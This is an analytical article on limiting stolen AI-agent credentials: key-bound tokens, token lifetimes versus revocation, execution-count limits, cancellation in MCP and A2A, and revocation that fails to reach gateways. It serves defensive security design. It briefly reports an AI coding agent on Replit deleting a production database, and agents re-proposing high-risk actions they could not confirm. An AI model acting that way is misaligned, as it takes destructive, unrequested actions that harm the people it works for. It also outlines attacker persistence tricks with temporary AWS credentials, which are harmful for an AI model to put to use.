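Ping Identity's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) in the AuthPlayground* describes an agent that retrieves customer information. In its example, someone copies the agent's token from memory or a log. With DPoP, the thief can't sign the statement that each new call requires. Copying an old statement doesn't help much, because it works for only one type of request to one address, soon becomes too old, and carries an identifier that the tool server can refuse to accept twice.

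Mutual TLS does the same with a certificate. The agent proves it has the certificate's private key when it opens the encrypted connection, and the tool server checks that the certificate matches the token. Both methods can protect refresh tokens too.

The protection fails if the thief gets the private key. An agent that stores its key and token in the same folder can lose both in one theft. A security chip that signs statements without releasing the key prevents this, but a thief who controls the machine can still make the chip sign statements. Fett and colleagues describe an attacker who prepares statements with future timestamps and takes them away to use later. A tool server can block that by requiring each statement to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued. Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence against malicious code running inside the client except keeping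 the code out.

Tool servers also have to support the check. The IETF recommends key-bound tokens but accepts that architecture or performance may rule them out. DPoP covers only web requests, but MCP also connects agents to tools on the same computer. *EPOP* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, would extend key-bound tokens to MCP and other kinds of connection.

### Temporary credentials that outlive their key

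Someone with a long-lived AWS key can often use it to create temporary credentials, some of which last up to 36 hours. Kruse warns in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* that replacing the key doesn't invalidate temporary credentials already obtained with it. If a thief uses the support agent's stolen AWS key to create 36-hour credentials at 9:05 and an engineer deletes the key at 9:20, the thief could keep access until 21:05 the next day.

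CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* reports that intruders have used this method and that their temporary sessions kept working after the victim deactivated the original key.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that these credentials "cannot be revoked", while AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says customers can revoke them. The credentials remain formally valid, but AWS checks the permissions behind them on every request, so an engineer can block their use by removing those permissions. The change may take a few minutes.

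CrowdStrike recommends attaching a deny-all policy to the compromised user. Kruse also describes a narrower policy that denies only requests made with temporary credentials issued before a chosen time. The engineer should disable the key first and choose a time after that, because otherwise the thief can create new credentials that the policy doesn't cover. Customers can't use such a policy to restrict temporary credentials created by the root user (the account's owner), so AWS advises against creating them.

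The same problem occurs outside AWS. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking a token doesn't stop a second token that was already created with it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a delegated credential should never expire later than its parent. If the monthly reports agent's token expires at 10:00, its sub-agent's token must expire by then too. This limits the delay, but if someone revokes the parent at 9:20, the sub-agent's token could still work until 10:00. If the parent is an API key with no expiry date, the rule sets no limit.

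### The load on the issuer

If N agents each renew one token every T seconds, the issuer handles N/T renewals per second. For 10,000 agents with five-minute tokens, that is 10,000/300, or about 33 per second. One-hour tokens would need about 3 per second and one-minute tokens about 167. Because an MCP token works at only one tool server, agents that each use five servers need five times as many renewals.

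This is still far less work than checking every call with the issuer, which would take 50,000 lookups a second if the 10,000 agents each made five calls a second. But renewals can come in bursts. If all the agents restart at 9:00, they will all try to renew just before 9:05 unless the software varies the timing.

Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the issuer. An agent that renews its one-hour token halfway through always has about 30 minutes left at renewal, so it can keep working through an issuer outage of nearly that length. With a five-minute token, it would have only two and a half minutes left. A ten-minute outage would therefore stop every agent using five-minute tokens but none using one-hour tokens.

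### Tasks that outlast a token

The monthly reports agent might need three hours for a task but have a token that lasts only one. If it has a refresh token, it can renew its access twice without involving anyone. Otherwise the work stops after an hour, possibly at night, until a person logs in.

A contributor to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at Arcade.dev, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, found that some agent clients never requested refresh tokens, so a connection would work on the first day and fail the next morning. The July 2026 version of MCP explains how to request them, guidance that the Agentic AI Foundation links to agents' long-running tasks. The issuer can still decline, and MCP tells clients not to assume that they will get a refresh token.

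When a tool server refuses a call because the token has expired, the agent can usually renew the token and repeat the call. An interrupted series of calls is harder to resume. If the billing agent has issued 250 of 400 invoices, it needs a reliable record of which ones it issued, or it may bill some customers twice. Surapani and colleagues add that a new token doesn't by itself restore the purpose for which someone approved the old one.

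A token can also last too long for its task. If the support agent finishes with a customer in two minutes, a thief could still use its one-hour token for another 58 minutes. Surapani and colleagues therefore suggest limiting credentials by task as well as by time, for instance by capping the number of uses. Routine renewals should be automatic, since people who get frequent requests start approving them by reflex. In the *Five-Plane* design, a controller grants long-running agents a series of short-lived credentials, and each renewal appears in the audit records.

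### The lifetimes providers allow

An operator can't always choose a short TTL. Okta, which sells identity software, enforces a five-minute minimum for access tokens, including those of AI agents. It gives no technical reason for the minimum and plans to lower it for agents. Changing the TTL also affects every program that uses the same issuer, so a company that wants shorter-lived tokens for only its billing agent must give that agent a separate issuer.

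| Credential | Lifetime | Can the operator change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Okta access token for an agent | At least 5 minutes | Yes, above the minimum |
| Okta access token from the built-in issuer | 60 minutes | No |
| Okta refresh token from the built-in issuer | 90 days | No |
| Microsoft Entra access token | 10 minutes to one day | Yes, with exceptions |
| AWS session for a role (a set of permissions that users or programs take on) | One hour by default, up to 12 hours | Yes |

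Microsoft's exceptions include managed identities, which let programs on its cloud log in without a stored secret. Customers can't configure token lifetimes for managed identities, so an agent that uses one gets the lifetime Microsoft sets.

Microsoft also issues tokens that last up to 28 hours to software that supports continuous access evaluation, which lets tool servers react to security events before a token expires. Flanagan describes the related CAEP standard as a controlled way to extend token lifetimes. If an event never arrives, however, a thief can keep access for much longer.

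In a post, AWS justifies 12-hour sessions as convenient because people don't have to log in repeatedly, but it also warns that long sessions make it harder to cut off an employee who leaves. The convenience matters less for an agent, because its software can renew the session automatically.

Gupta, in *Token Management for AI Agents*, recommends that agents' access tokens last 5 to 15 minutes. This is a rule of thumb not based on measurements, but it is close to the shortest lifetimes available, such as AWS's 15-minute minimum for temporary credentials.

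### Keys that never expire

Many tools still offer only API keys that never expire, partly because such keys are easy to use. A developer pastes one string into the settings and the program works. With expiring tokens, the tool's maker has to run a service that issues them, and every customer's software has to renew them on time. Flanagan notes that long-lived keys are convenient and stable for services that log in to other services without a person present.

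Fixed keys also suit MCP tools on the agent's own computer, because their credentials are stored in environment settings, which don't renew a token when it expires. AWS recommends temporary credentials but still offers access keys that, according to AWS's *Secure access keys*, remain valid until someone revokes them.

A company can limit the lifetime of such keys itself by replacing them on a schedule. Software creates a new key, gives it to the agent, checks that it works and then deletes the old one, since any stolen copy would otherwise keep working. Both keys need to work for a short time so that calls in progress don't fail.

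For example, a customer asked Red Hat for automation software tokens that last six hours and a job that replaces them every four. A stolen token would then work for between two and six hours, depending on when the thief copied it. But the software didn't allow tokens created this way to have a shorter lifetime than its general default, which pushed customers towards long-lived tokens.

Rotation every 90 days is much weaker. The known thefts of Salesforce data through Drift lasted about ten days, so a 90-day schedule would have had roughly a one-in-nine chance of replacing the tokens in that period, and that would have helped only if the thief couldn't copy the new ones. Rotation works better against old leaks. In half of the projects that Apiiro found with secrets in Claude Code settings files, the secret had been public for at least 217 days. If the owners had replaced those keys every 90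 days and kept the new ones out of the files, the published copies would have stopped working months earlier.

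## Revocation and expiry compared by the actions they allow

A stolen token stops working when it expires or when a revocation takes effect, whichever happens first. Revocation takes effect only after three periods have passed: the detection time, the time someone takes to decide on revocation, and the revocation delay. Together they make up the company's response time. A thief who can't renew the token can take at most this many actions:

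accepted actions per second × the smaller of (the token's remaining life, the response time)

A thief who can renew a stolen token can keep acting after it expires. The maximum number of actions is then the number accepted per second multiplied by the time it takes to respond to the theft, in seconds.

Suppose a thief copies the billing agent's one-hour token at 9:20, when it has 40 minutes left, and makes five calls a second. An alarm goes off at 9:30, an engineer decides to revoke the token at 9:35, and the tool server starts refusing it at 9:36. The response time is 16 minutes, so the thief makes 4,800 calls. If the alarm had gone off at 10:10, the token would already have expired at 10:00, after the thief had made 12,000 calls.

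A stolen token's remaining life depends on when the theft happens. A thief who copies the token at a random moment gets half its TTL on average, and one who copies it as soon as it is issued gets the full TTL. If the tool server allows extra time for clock differences, the thief gets that time too.

The rate in the formula is the fastest the tool server will accept, since a thief may call it much faster than the agent normally does. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) describes a similar formula by Michał Piszczek, which multiplies the time a revocation takes by the accepted action rate and the average irreversible impact of an action. A 15-minute token allows 90,000 actions at 100 a second, or 4,500 if the tool server accepts only five a second.

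The time in Piszczek's formula is essentially the revocation delay, so it leaves out detection time, which in some thefts is nearly all of the response time.

### Three worked cases

The table gives the number of calls a thief can make with a token copied just after issue, at five calls a second. It assumes that software revokes the token as soon as someone notices the theft.

| | One-hour token, thief can't renew | Five-minute token, thief can't renew | One-hour token, thief can renew | Five-minute token, thief can renew |
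|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft unnoticed for ten days, 5-second revocation delay | 18,000 | 1,500 | 4.32 million | 4.32 million |
| Alarm after 30 seconds, 5-second revocation delay | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Alarm after 30 seconds, signed token checked without the issuer | 18,000 | 1,500 | Up to 18,150 | Up to 1,650 |

If nobody notices the theft for ten days, roughly as long as the known Salesforce thefts through Drift lasted, and the thief can't renew the credential, it expires long before anyone revokes it. Only the TTL then limits how long the thief can use it, so cutting the TTL from an hour to five minutes removes eleven-twelfths of the thief's calls.

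The shorter TTL does nothing to stop a thief who can renew the credential, and faster revocation helps very little. Cutting the revocation delay from 16 minutes, the median for older Google keys, to five seconds would prevent about 4,800 of more than four million calls, while noticing the theft one day earlier would prevent 432,000.

If an alarm goes off after 30 seconds, however, revocation stops the thief after 35 seconds, and a shorter TTL would help only if it were under 35 seconds. This result depends heavily on the decision to revoke taking no time. If an engineer needs ten minutes to confirm that the alarm is real, a thief with a one-hour token makes 3,175 calls. A five-minute token would expire first and limit the thief to 1,500 calls.

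Making the decision reversible can shorten it. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A company could let software suspend an agent on suspicion and have a person decide whether to retire it. A false alarm would then delay some work.

In the third case the alarm is just as fast, but the tool servers check only the token's signature and expiry time. The revocation delay is therefore the rest of the token's life, and the alarm doesn't help against a thief who can't renew. If the thief can renew, the alarm lets the issuer refuse the next renewal, but the thief may have obtained a new token a moment earlier, in which case the total is 30 seconds plus one full TTL. Here a shorter TTL helps against both kinds of thief, because the TTL limits the revocation delay.

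Neither revocation nor expiry helps much if the thief needs very little time. The thieves who took decoy Amazon credentials tried them within ten seconds. If one call can export the whole customer list, a thief can finish before a five-minute token expires and before the fastest alarm in the table goes off. The company has to prevent that call, for example by giving the credential a narrower scope.

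### Parakhin's comparison of four methods

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares revocation and expiry with a third control, the execution-count limit, which caps the number of actions a credential permits before the agent must renew it. Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, argues that this limit suits fast agents better than any time limit.

Parakhin compares a token to a processor's copy of data from shared memory. Processors keep these copies because reading a nearby copy is faster. When one processor changes the original, the other copies are out of date, and the hardware needs rules for discarding them. A token similarly records a permission that the issuer granted earlier, and a revocation changes the original permission without changing the tokens that record it.

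Parakhin matches the states of a standard hardware protocol to the states of a permission. An agent may be the only holder of a permission, share it with other agents, be able to pass it on, or have lost it. The match is incomplete because hardware copies have no equivalent of an expiry time or a count limit. Parakhin checked the match by listing the possible changes of state, without a machine-checked proof. But the limits below follow from simple multiplication, so they don't depend on the analogy.

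Each limit is the most actions an agent can take after the issuer begins a revocation. The results come from a simulation of a sales agent that takes 100 actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The issuer revokes the agent's credential at the start.

| Method | Most actions after revocation | Setting in the simulation | Actions in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | Rate × network delay | Network delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
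| Checks at intervals | Rate × (network delay + time between checks) | A check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Expiry | Rate × TTL | TTL of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Execution-count limit | The limit itself | 50 actions | 50 |

If a token with a count limit permits 50 actions and the agent has used 30 when someone revokes its access, the agent can take 20 more. It then has to ask the issuer for a new token, and the issuer refuses. A faster agent uses up the 20 sooner but doesn't get any more. Under each of the other three limits, a faster agent can take more actions.

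Because the count starts at revocation, this result doesn't cover the time before anyone notices a theft. In the ten-day case, the issuer has no reason to refuse a renewal, so a thief who has the refresh token and makes five calls a second would renew every ten seconds and still make 4.32 million calls.

A thief who has only the access token gets at most 50 actions in total, however long the theft goes unnoticed, provided that something outside the thief's control counts them. The real agent would run out early, since both draw on the same 50 actions. A company could treat an unexpectedly early refusal as a sign of theft.

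### How far the simulation supports the claims

Parakhin ran the sales simulation ten times for each method, and each method gave the same result every time because nothing in the simulation varies. The agent takes exactly 100 actions per tick, so pushed revocation allows 100 × 5 actions and expiry allows 100 × 60. The runs confirm that the program carries out the formulas correctly, but they are not evidence about how real agents, networks or issuers behave.

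One of the matches also depends on a network delay of one tick, although the settings give five. With a delay of five ticks, checks every 23 ticks should allow up to 100 × (5 + 23), or 2,800 actions. Parakhin's prediction of 2,400 is 100 × (1 + 23).

In the main result, the count limit allowed 1/120 as many actions as expiry, but it also requires 120 times as many renewals. An agent with a 60-tick token renews once every 6,000 actions, while one with a limit of 50 renews every 50 actions. At this speed, a token that lasted half a tick would also allow 50 actions and need renewing just as often. Most of the gain therefore comes from contacting the issuer more often.

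The count limit still has an advantage when the speed changes. If a thief worked ten times as fast as the agent, the half-tick token would allow 500 actions and the count limit would still allow 50. An operator using the count limit doesn't need to predict how fast a thief will work, which is often impossible.

Parakhin puts the overhead of a 50-action limit at 2%, because one action in 50 requires a renewal. This figure leaves out the time spent waiting for renewals. If a renewal takes one tick, as the calculation assumes, a sales agent that waited for each one would work for half a tick and then wait for a whole tick, so it would spend two-thirds of its time waiting. An agent could avoid some of the waiting by renewing before it runs out of actions.

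The load on the issuer also grows. If each token allowed 50 calls, ten thousand agents making five calls a second each would need 1,000 renewals a second, compared with about 33 for five-minute tokens. Each agent would use up its allowance in ten seconds, so an issuer outage longer than that would stop all of them.

The count limit did no better than expiry in Parakhin's second scenario, where a bank discovers at tick 100 that a payment agent is compromised and has to revoke a chain of delegated permissions. The agents act at random, about once every two ticks.

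| Method | Average actions after revocation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| Expiry | 29.9 | 2.6 |
| Execution-count limit | 32.3 | 13.0 |
| Checks at intervals | 35.3 | 2.9 |

The settings explain most of this. The tokens last 120 ticks and have 20 left when the bank revokes them. In that time, three agents that each act every other tick would take 30 actions, almost exactly the result for expiry. An agent this slow needs about 120 ticks to reach the count limit of 60 actions, which is the same as the TTL, so the two methods were about equally strict.

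The results for the count limit vary more because each agent reaches its limit at a different time. No credential exceeded its limit in any run, but the limit applies to each credential separately, so three agents with 60 actions each could together take up to 180. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives a smaller example: if a task passes to two purchasing agents and each may buy one item, their separate limits don't preserve the limit for the whole task.

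In the third scenario, an agent suddenly starts taking 12 actions per tick, and a program that scores agents' behaviour revokes its access. Expiry allowed an average of 2,950.8 actions and the count limit allowed 16.0, so Parakhin claims a 184-fold reduction. But the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no token expired. The comparison is therefore between a count limit and no limit, and a longer simulation would have produced a larger ratio. With the 60-tick tokens from the sales scenario, expiry would have allowed at most 720 actions at this speed, 45 times as many as the count limit.

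Checks at intervals allowed the fewest actions in this scenario, 10.8, because the next check usually came about two ticks after the revocation. Pushed revocation allowed 108, although it had done much better than checks at intervals in the sales scenario. Parakhin accepts that no ranking of the four methods holds in every scenario, and presents the count limit as a dependable upper limit on actions.

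Parakhin also concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not have credentials limited by time. None of the simulations tests that threshold, and the formulas don't produce one. At ten calls a second, a five-second token allows 50 actions, the same as the count limit in the sales scenario. An operator who can't cap the rate at the tool server would have a stronger reason to prefer a count limit.

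### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own remaining actions and asks for a renewal when none are left. This works if the agent's software is intact and the company only wants it to discover revocations sooner. It doesn't restrain a thief who has copied the token to another computer, because the thief can use software that doesn't count. To limit the thief's actions, the tool server or the issuer has to count them.

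Vault, HashiCorp's widely used secrets manager, already lets administrators limit how many times a token can be used. In an example in HashiCorp's *Tokens*, an administrator creates a token with a time to live (TTL) of one hour and a limit of two uses. Vault reduces the count with each request and refuses the third. The token stops working after its second use or after one hour, whichever comes first. A copy on another computer would draw on the same two uses.

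Vault counts only requests to Vault itself. If one of those requests returns a database password, the thief can use it to log in to the database any number of times until it expires or someone changes it.

Counting also requires a stored record. HashiCorp Vault's lighter batch tokens contain all the information Vault needs and take up no storage, so Vault has no record in which to keep a count. Batch tokens have a fixed TTL, and nobody can revoke them by hand. Vault's ordinary tokens support revocation, but creating each one takes several writes to storage.

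A count limit is therefore hard to combine with signed tokens that tool servers check on their own. If the invoice system contacts the issuer on every call to update a count, the same request can check whether someone has revoked the token. The system would then refuse the first call after a revocation. Parakhin's limit of 50 would no longer matter after that, though it would still help before anyone noticed the theft.

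A tool server that keeps the count itself doesn't need to contact the issuer. This is easier with MCP tokens because each one works at only one tool server. If that server runs on several machines, they need to share one count, because otherwise a thief could use the full allowance at each machine.

In *SAGA* (2025), a proposed security system for agents that contact one another, the receiving agent issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and checks both limits on every call. It also ties the token to the caller's key, so a different agent can't use a copy. A larger allowance reduces contact with the central registry but lets a compromised agent do more.

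SAGA also limits renewals. An agent needs a one-time key for each new token, and the receiving agent's owner decides how many keys each caller may have. One example policy gives a calendar agent 15 keys. With ten requests per token, the number used in SAGA's timing tests, it could make 150 requests before the owner had to allow more. This limit would stop a thief who could renew tokens, even if nobody had noticed the theft. It would also stop the real agent at the same point, so the owner has to estimate how much work the agent will do. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between about 28 seconds and six minutes.

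Single-use tokens can still permit repeated actions if there is no limit across renewals. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one $500 transfer. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, the issuer creates a second token, and the user pays twice.

Agents often propose the same action again even without an attacker. In the team's 10,152 tests, agents couldn't tell whether a high-risk action had succeeded, and they proposed it again in 39.8% of cases. The figure was 58% when a confirmation got lost and 46% after a timeout. An issuer that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a new token for every repeated request.

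Xu and colleagues fix this by having the issuer record the user's approval and the number of actions it covers. A new token for the same approval then allows only the actions that remain. They built one version that sends the agent a signed description of its permission and another that keeps everything on the server. Both prevented the repeats, so the stored record matters more than the form of the token. The extra steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average. The payment service must also recognise a repeated request, because after a crash it may be unclear whether the first transfer went through.

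### When a few actions are enough

A limit of 50 actions counts every action equally. For the billing agent, 50 invoice lookups expose 50 invoices, while 50 refunds of $2,000 cost the company $100,000. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most harmful actions within the limit and leaves this as an open problem.

A limit of 50 might not have prevented the damage in Parakhin's own example, in which an AI coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database. The paper presents the incident as a case of damage growing with speed and TTL, but deleting a database can take a single command.

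An operator can set a separate limit for each action according to the harm it can do. The billing agent's token might permit 500 lookups but only five refunds, worth at most $1,000 in total. A thief could steal no more than $1,000 in refunds with that token, whether it lasted five minutes or an hour. Because some actions do more harm than others, Piszczek's formula includes the average impact of an action, but an average can hide a rare and very harmful one. If the operator can't estimate the impact honestly, Piszczek recommends reporting only the number of actions at risk.

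### Which control matters more

The dispute over revocation and expiry is older than AI agents. In *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) answered the cryptographer Ronald Rivest's arguments against lists of revoked website certificates.

Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, now offers one that lasts 160 hours. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* justifies the short lifetime by describing revocation as unreliable, because many systems keep trusting a stolen certificate until it expires, even after someone has revoked it. The same reasoning applies to agents' tokens wherever tool servers don't check for revocations. A token expires without anyone having to detect a theft, decide to revoke the token or notify the tool server.

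Let's Encrypt has not made its six-day certificates the standard product. According to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*, customers have to choose them, and they suit those who have fully automated their renewals. A lifetime that works for a website is far too long for an agent's token. If a stolen token lasted 160 hours, as these certificates do, a thief making five calls a second could make 2.88 million calls before it expired.

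The case for prompt revocation is strongest when the company knows immediately that access should end. Surapani and colleagues list reasons for revocation other than theft, such as a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool or a change of model. The detection time in these cases is close to zero, so waiting for even a five-minute token to expire would give the agent up to five minutes of access it should no longer have. Prompt revocation also makes longer-lived tokens less risky.

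An operator has to choose a TTL and a revocation method without knowing how quickly anyone will notice a theft. Suppose alarms detect 90% of thefts after 30 seconds and the other 10% go unnoticed for ten days. Suppose also that the thieves copy a token just after issue, make five calls a second with it, and can't renew it.

| | Average calls with expiry only | Average calls with expiry and 5-second revocation |
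|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 18,000 | 1,958 |
| Five-minute token | 1,500 | 308 |

Under these assumptions, five-minute tokens with no revocation do slightly better than one-hour tokens with very fast revocation. The 10% of thefts that nobody notices account for 92% of the calls made with stolen one-hour tokens. The alarms would have to catch about 93% of thefts for the one-hour tokens to do better. Few companies could show that their alarms are that good, because they don't know how many thefts they have missed.

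Revocation and expiry work best together because each covers cases the other misses. Surapani and colleagues consider the strongest design to be a permanent identity record combined with short-lived, narrow permissions, though they accept that other designs may suit some systems. The company can revoke the identity at any time, and the permissions soon expire on any system the revocation doesn't reach.

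These averages leave out thieves who can renew the stolen credential. If one theft in a hundred involved such a thief, who then went unnoticed for ten days, it would add about 43,000 calls to the average, far more than any figure in the table. For a company in that position, protecting refresh tokens and noticing thefts sooner would help more than cutting the TTL from an hour to five minutes or the revocation delay from a minute to a second.

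Limiting the total time over which a token can be renewed also helps. Vault calls this limit the maximum TTL. In HashiCorp's example, a token lasts 30 minutes and its holder can renew it repeatedly until 24 hours after its creation. A thief who took the token at the start and stayed unnoticed for ten days would make at most 432,000 calls instead of 4.32 million. The default maximum is 32 days, which would not have interrupted this thief, so an operator has to choose a shorter one. With a 24-hour maximum, the agent must log in again every day, and the limit works only if the thief hasn't also stolen the agent's login secret.

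## What can continue after a credential is revoked

At 9:05 the billing agent schedules 40 refunds through the payment service, to be sent at midnight. The service checks the agent's token and queues 40 jobs. At 9:20 an engineer revokes the token, and a minute later every tool server rejects it. The refunds still go out at midnight, because the payment service checked the token when it accepted the jobs and doesn't check it again when it runs them.

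A revoked token can't authorise new calls, but tools may already have accepted work, and other programs may hold permissions that came from the token. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang describe several ways an agent's authority can outlast its original credential.

| What can continue | Why revoking the agent's token may not stop it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
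| Queued jobs and retries | The queue accepted them before the revocation | A new permission check just before each job runs, or deleting the jobs |
| Scheduled tasks and automatic callbacks | A timer or an outside event starts them | Removing the schedule as well as the jobs it has already created |
| Sub-agents | They have their own tokens | Revoking those tokens too |
| Reservations and half-finished operations | The service may not check the token again before completing them | A check before completion, or releasing the reservation |
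| Gateways with a cached permission | They decide from an old copy | Delivering the revocation to each gateway, or letting the copy expire |

Schedules are easy to overlook. If the billing agent had set up a nightly refund run, deleting tonight's 40 jobs would leave the schedule in place to create more tomorrow. Shutting down the agent's program wouldn't help either, because the schedule belongs to the payment service.

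A thief can use a stolen token to set up work that continues after the token is revoked. The formula for comparing revocation with expiry counts the calls a thief can make before the token stops working, but one call may create a job that runs every night for months. A thief may therefore do more harm with a five-minute token that can create schedules than with an hour-long token that can't.

### Cancelling a task is only a request

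Some tool calls take minutes or hours, so MCP lets a tool server respond with a task identifier, and the agent's client software checks later for the result. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this feature moved from the experimental part of the standard into a separate extension in July 2026.

The client can ask the server to cancel a task, but under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge the request and is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may then remain "working", and may later change to "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, and it doesn't have to check the status again. The company may therefore never learn whether the refunds went out, even if the client and server both follow the protocol.

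Cancelling an ordinary MCP request may also fail to stop the work. The server should stop working on a cancelled request, but Model Context Protocol lets it ignore the cancellation notice if it can't cancel the request or has already finished. The client should ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels, even though that reply might be the only message showing that the action took effect.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents assign tasks to one another, even when different companies built them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that the server attempts to cancel a task when asked, "but success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their internal state or tools, so the company whose agent assigned the task may be unable to check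 what is still running.

Zhu and Wang defend this design because servers couldn't always honor a guarantee of cancellation. Remote work may already be past the point where anyone can stop it. They think the mistake is treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped.

The order of the emergency steps also matters, because revoking the billing agent's token at 9:20 can leave the agent unable to cancel its own tasks if the tool server requires a valid token. Another client may be unable to find those tasks, since A2A lets each client see only the tasks it has permission to access and MCP's extension has no command for listing tasks. Keeping the token valid would be dangerous if a thief has a copy. A company can avoid this problem by recording every task identifier outside the agent and arranging, where the tool allows it, for a separate operator credential to cancel the tasks.

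Stop commands can also fail inside the software that runs the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small programs without an AI model and recorded exactly when each action took effect. None of the frameworks did everything its stop controls imply. In some tests, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled or had timed out, for example when the tool was running in a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt.

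One framework avoids part of the problem by rejecting time limits on tools it can't interrupt. Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks that blocks any action from a cancelled run. It prevented every failure seen in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write, but it can block only actions that pass through it. The tests show that these failures occur in particular versions of the software, but not how often a cancelled agent goes on to do harm in ordinary use.

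### Chains of sub-agents

Suppose the monthly reports agent has given a sub-agent a token for reading invoices, and the sub-agent has passed a narrower token to a third agent at another company. If an engineer then revokes the reports agent's token, the other two agents may keep working, depending on how they got their tokens.

With token exchange, every new token comes from the issuer. South notes that this makes revocation simpler but slows each handover, because the agent has to contact the issuer. Macaroons and similar tokens avoid that step, but the issuer may then have no record of who holds the new tokens. A tool server that checks them offline also won't detect that the original has been revoked.

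South describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved, with no clear and immediate way to extend it to tokens that agents have already passed on. Systems could notify each other of a revocation through security event messages. Another emerging method, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a company's login service tell an application to end a user's access. Both methods require every system in the chain to support them.

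Revoking all of an agent's credentials also does not remove the agent, which may still have a registration and trusted connections to other systems. Someone could use these to obtain new credentials. South therefore recommends deleting the agent's identity after a compromise and removing it from every connected system's access lists. The company must also transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned. Companies use a standard to manage staff accounts, and a proposed extension to it would let them delete agents in a similar way.

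Revoking every token in the chain doesn't stop an unrelated agent that has already used the compromised agent's output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart-home system where a planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a faulty entry. If an alarm went off before the assistant read the schedule, blocking the schedule prevented every faulty lamp command. If the alarm went off 15 seconds after the assistant started work, an average of 13 faulty commands still went through, as many as when nobody intervened.

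The assistant was acting within its own permissions, so revoking the planner's credential would not have stopped it. Shutting down the whole team of agents stopped the faulty commands, but also ended the assistant's useful work. Zhan and colleagues built a system that records which agents have read which outputs. In one version it withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. No faulty command went through after that, and an unrelated automation agent kept working normally.

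### Six stages of a revocation

A company with many gateways needs to know when it can call a revocation complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sending system puts a signed message about it in a queue.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** The receiver checks the message and saves it.
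- **C4:** Every gateway that might accept the old permission starts refusing it and sends back a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden action takes effect through any of those gateways during a set period.

A revocation counts as complete if C0 holds and C4 and C5 hold for every gateway. The stages between C0 and C4 show that the message is making progress. To confirm C5, someone has to check the files or database records the agent could have changed, because a gateway's own log might be wrong.

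The paper's argument that C0 to C3 can't prove completion compares two situations. In both, the issuer records the revocation and the receiver acknowledges and saves the message. In one, the receiver passes the revocation to all its gateways, and they refuse every later call. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails, and that gateway lets a call through.

The evidence from C0 to C3 is identical in the two situations, so any rule that uses only this evidence must give the same answer in both. A rule that answers "complete" is wrong when a call got through, and a rule that answers "not complete" can never confirm a revocation that worked. Better software for analysing these four stages can't solve this.

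The argument does not apply to systems with stronger guarantees. For example, if every gateway refuses all calls when its information is more than 30 seconds old, the company can rely on that rule without a receipt from each gateway.

Receipts from all the gateways don't establish that a revocation is complete either, because a gateway may have let a call through before it sent its receipt. Liu and colleagues compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete, one that stopped at C4 was wrong about five, and their full rule made no mistakes. They chose these cases to test their own monitoring program, so the counts show how the rules differ but don't estimate how often each would be wrong in practice.

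### A revocation that reached half the gateways

Liu and colleagues also tested a real network of 16 rented machines. Eight were gateways, and two were receivers that each served four gateways. When a user's session ended, Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent both receivers a standard security event. The team then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call would create a file or a database record if a gateway allowed it.

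In the normal case, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The team then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways and left everything else working. The receiver still acknowledged and saved the revocation, so Keycloak's records showed a successful delivery. But the receiver's gateways never got the message. They allowed all 112 calls they received, and all 112 took effect. The other four gateways refused the remaining 113.

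The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. When the team restored the connection, the four gateways confirmed the revocation and refused every call.

The 49.8% figure reflects the test's layout, not a failure rate, because the team had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the four gateways it was going to cut off. If the affected receiver had served only one of the eight gateways, about 28 calls would have taken effect. The test shows that a revocation can look successful to the sender while part of the system does not act on it, but it does not measure how often this happens.

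Ordinary retries might not repair such a failure, because a sender retries only unacknowledged messages and the receiver had already acknowledged this one. Liu and colleagues suggest retrying when a gateway has not sent a receipt, or giving gateways another place to check for revocations.

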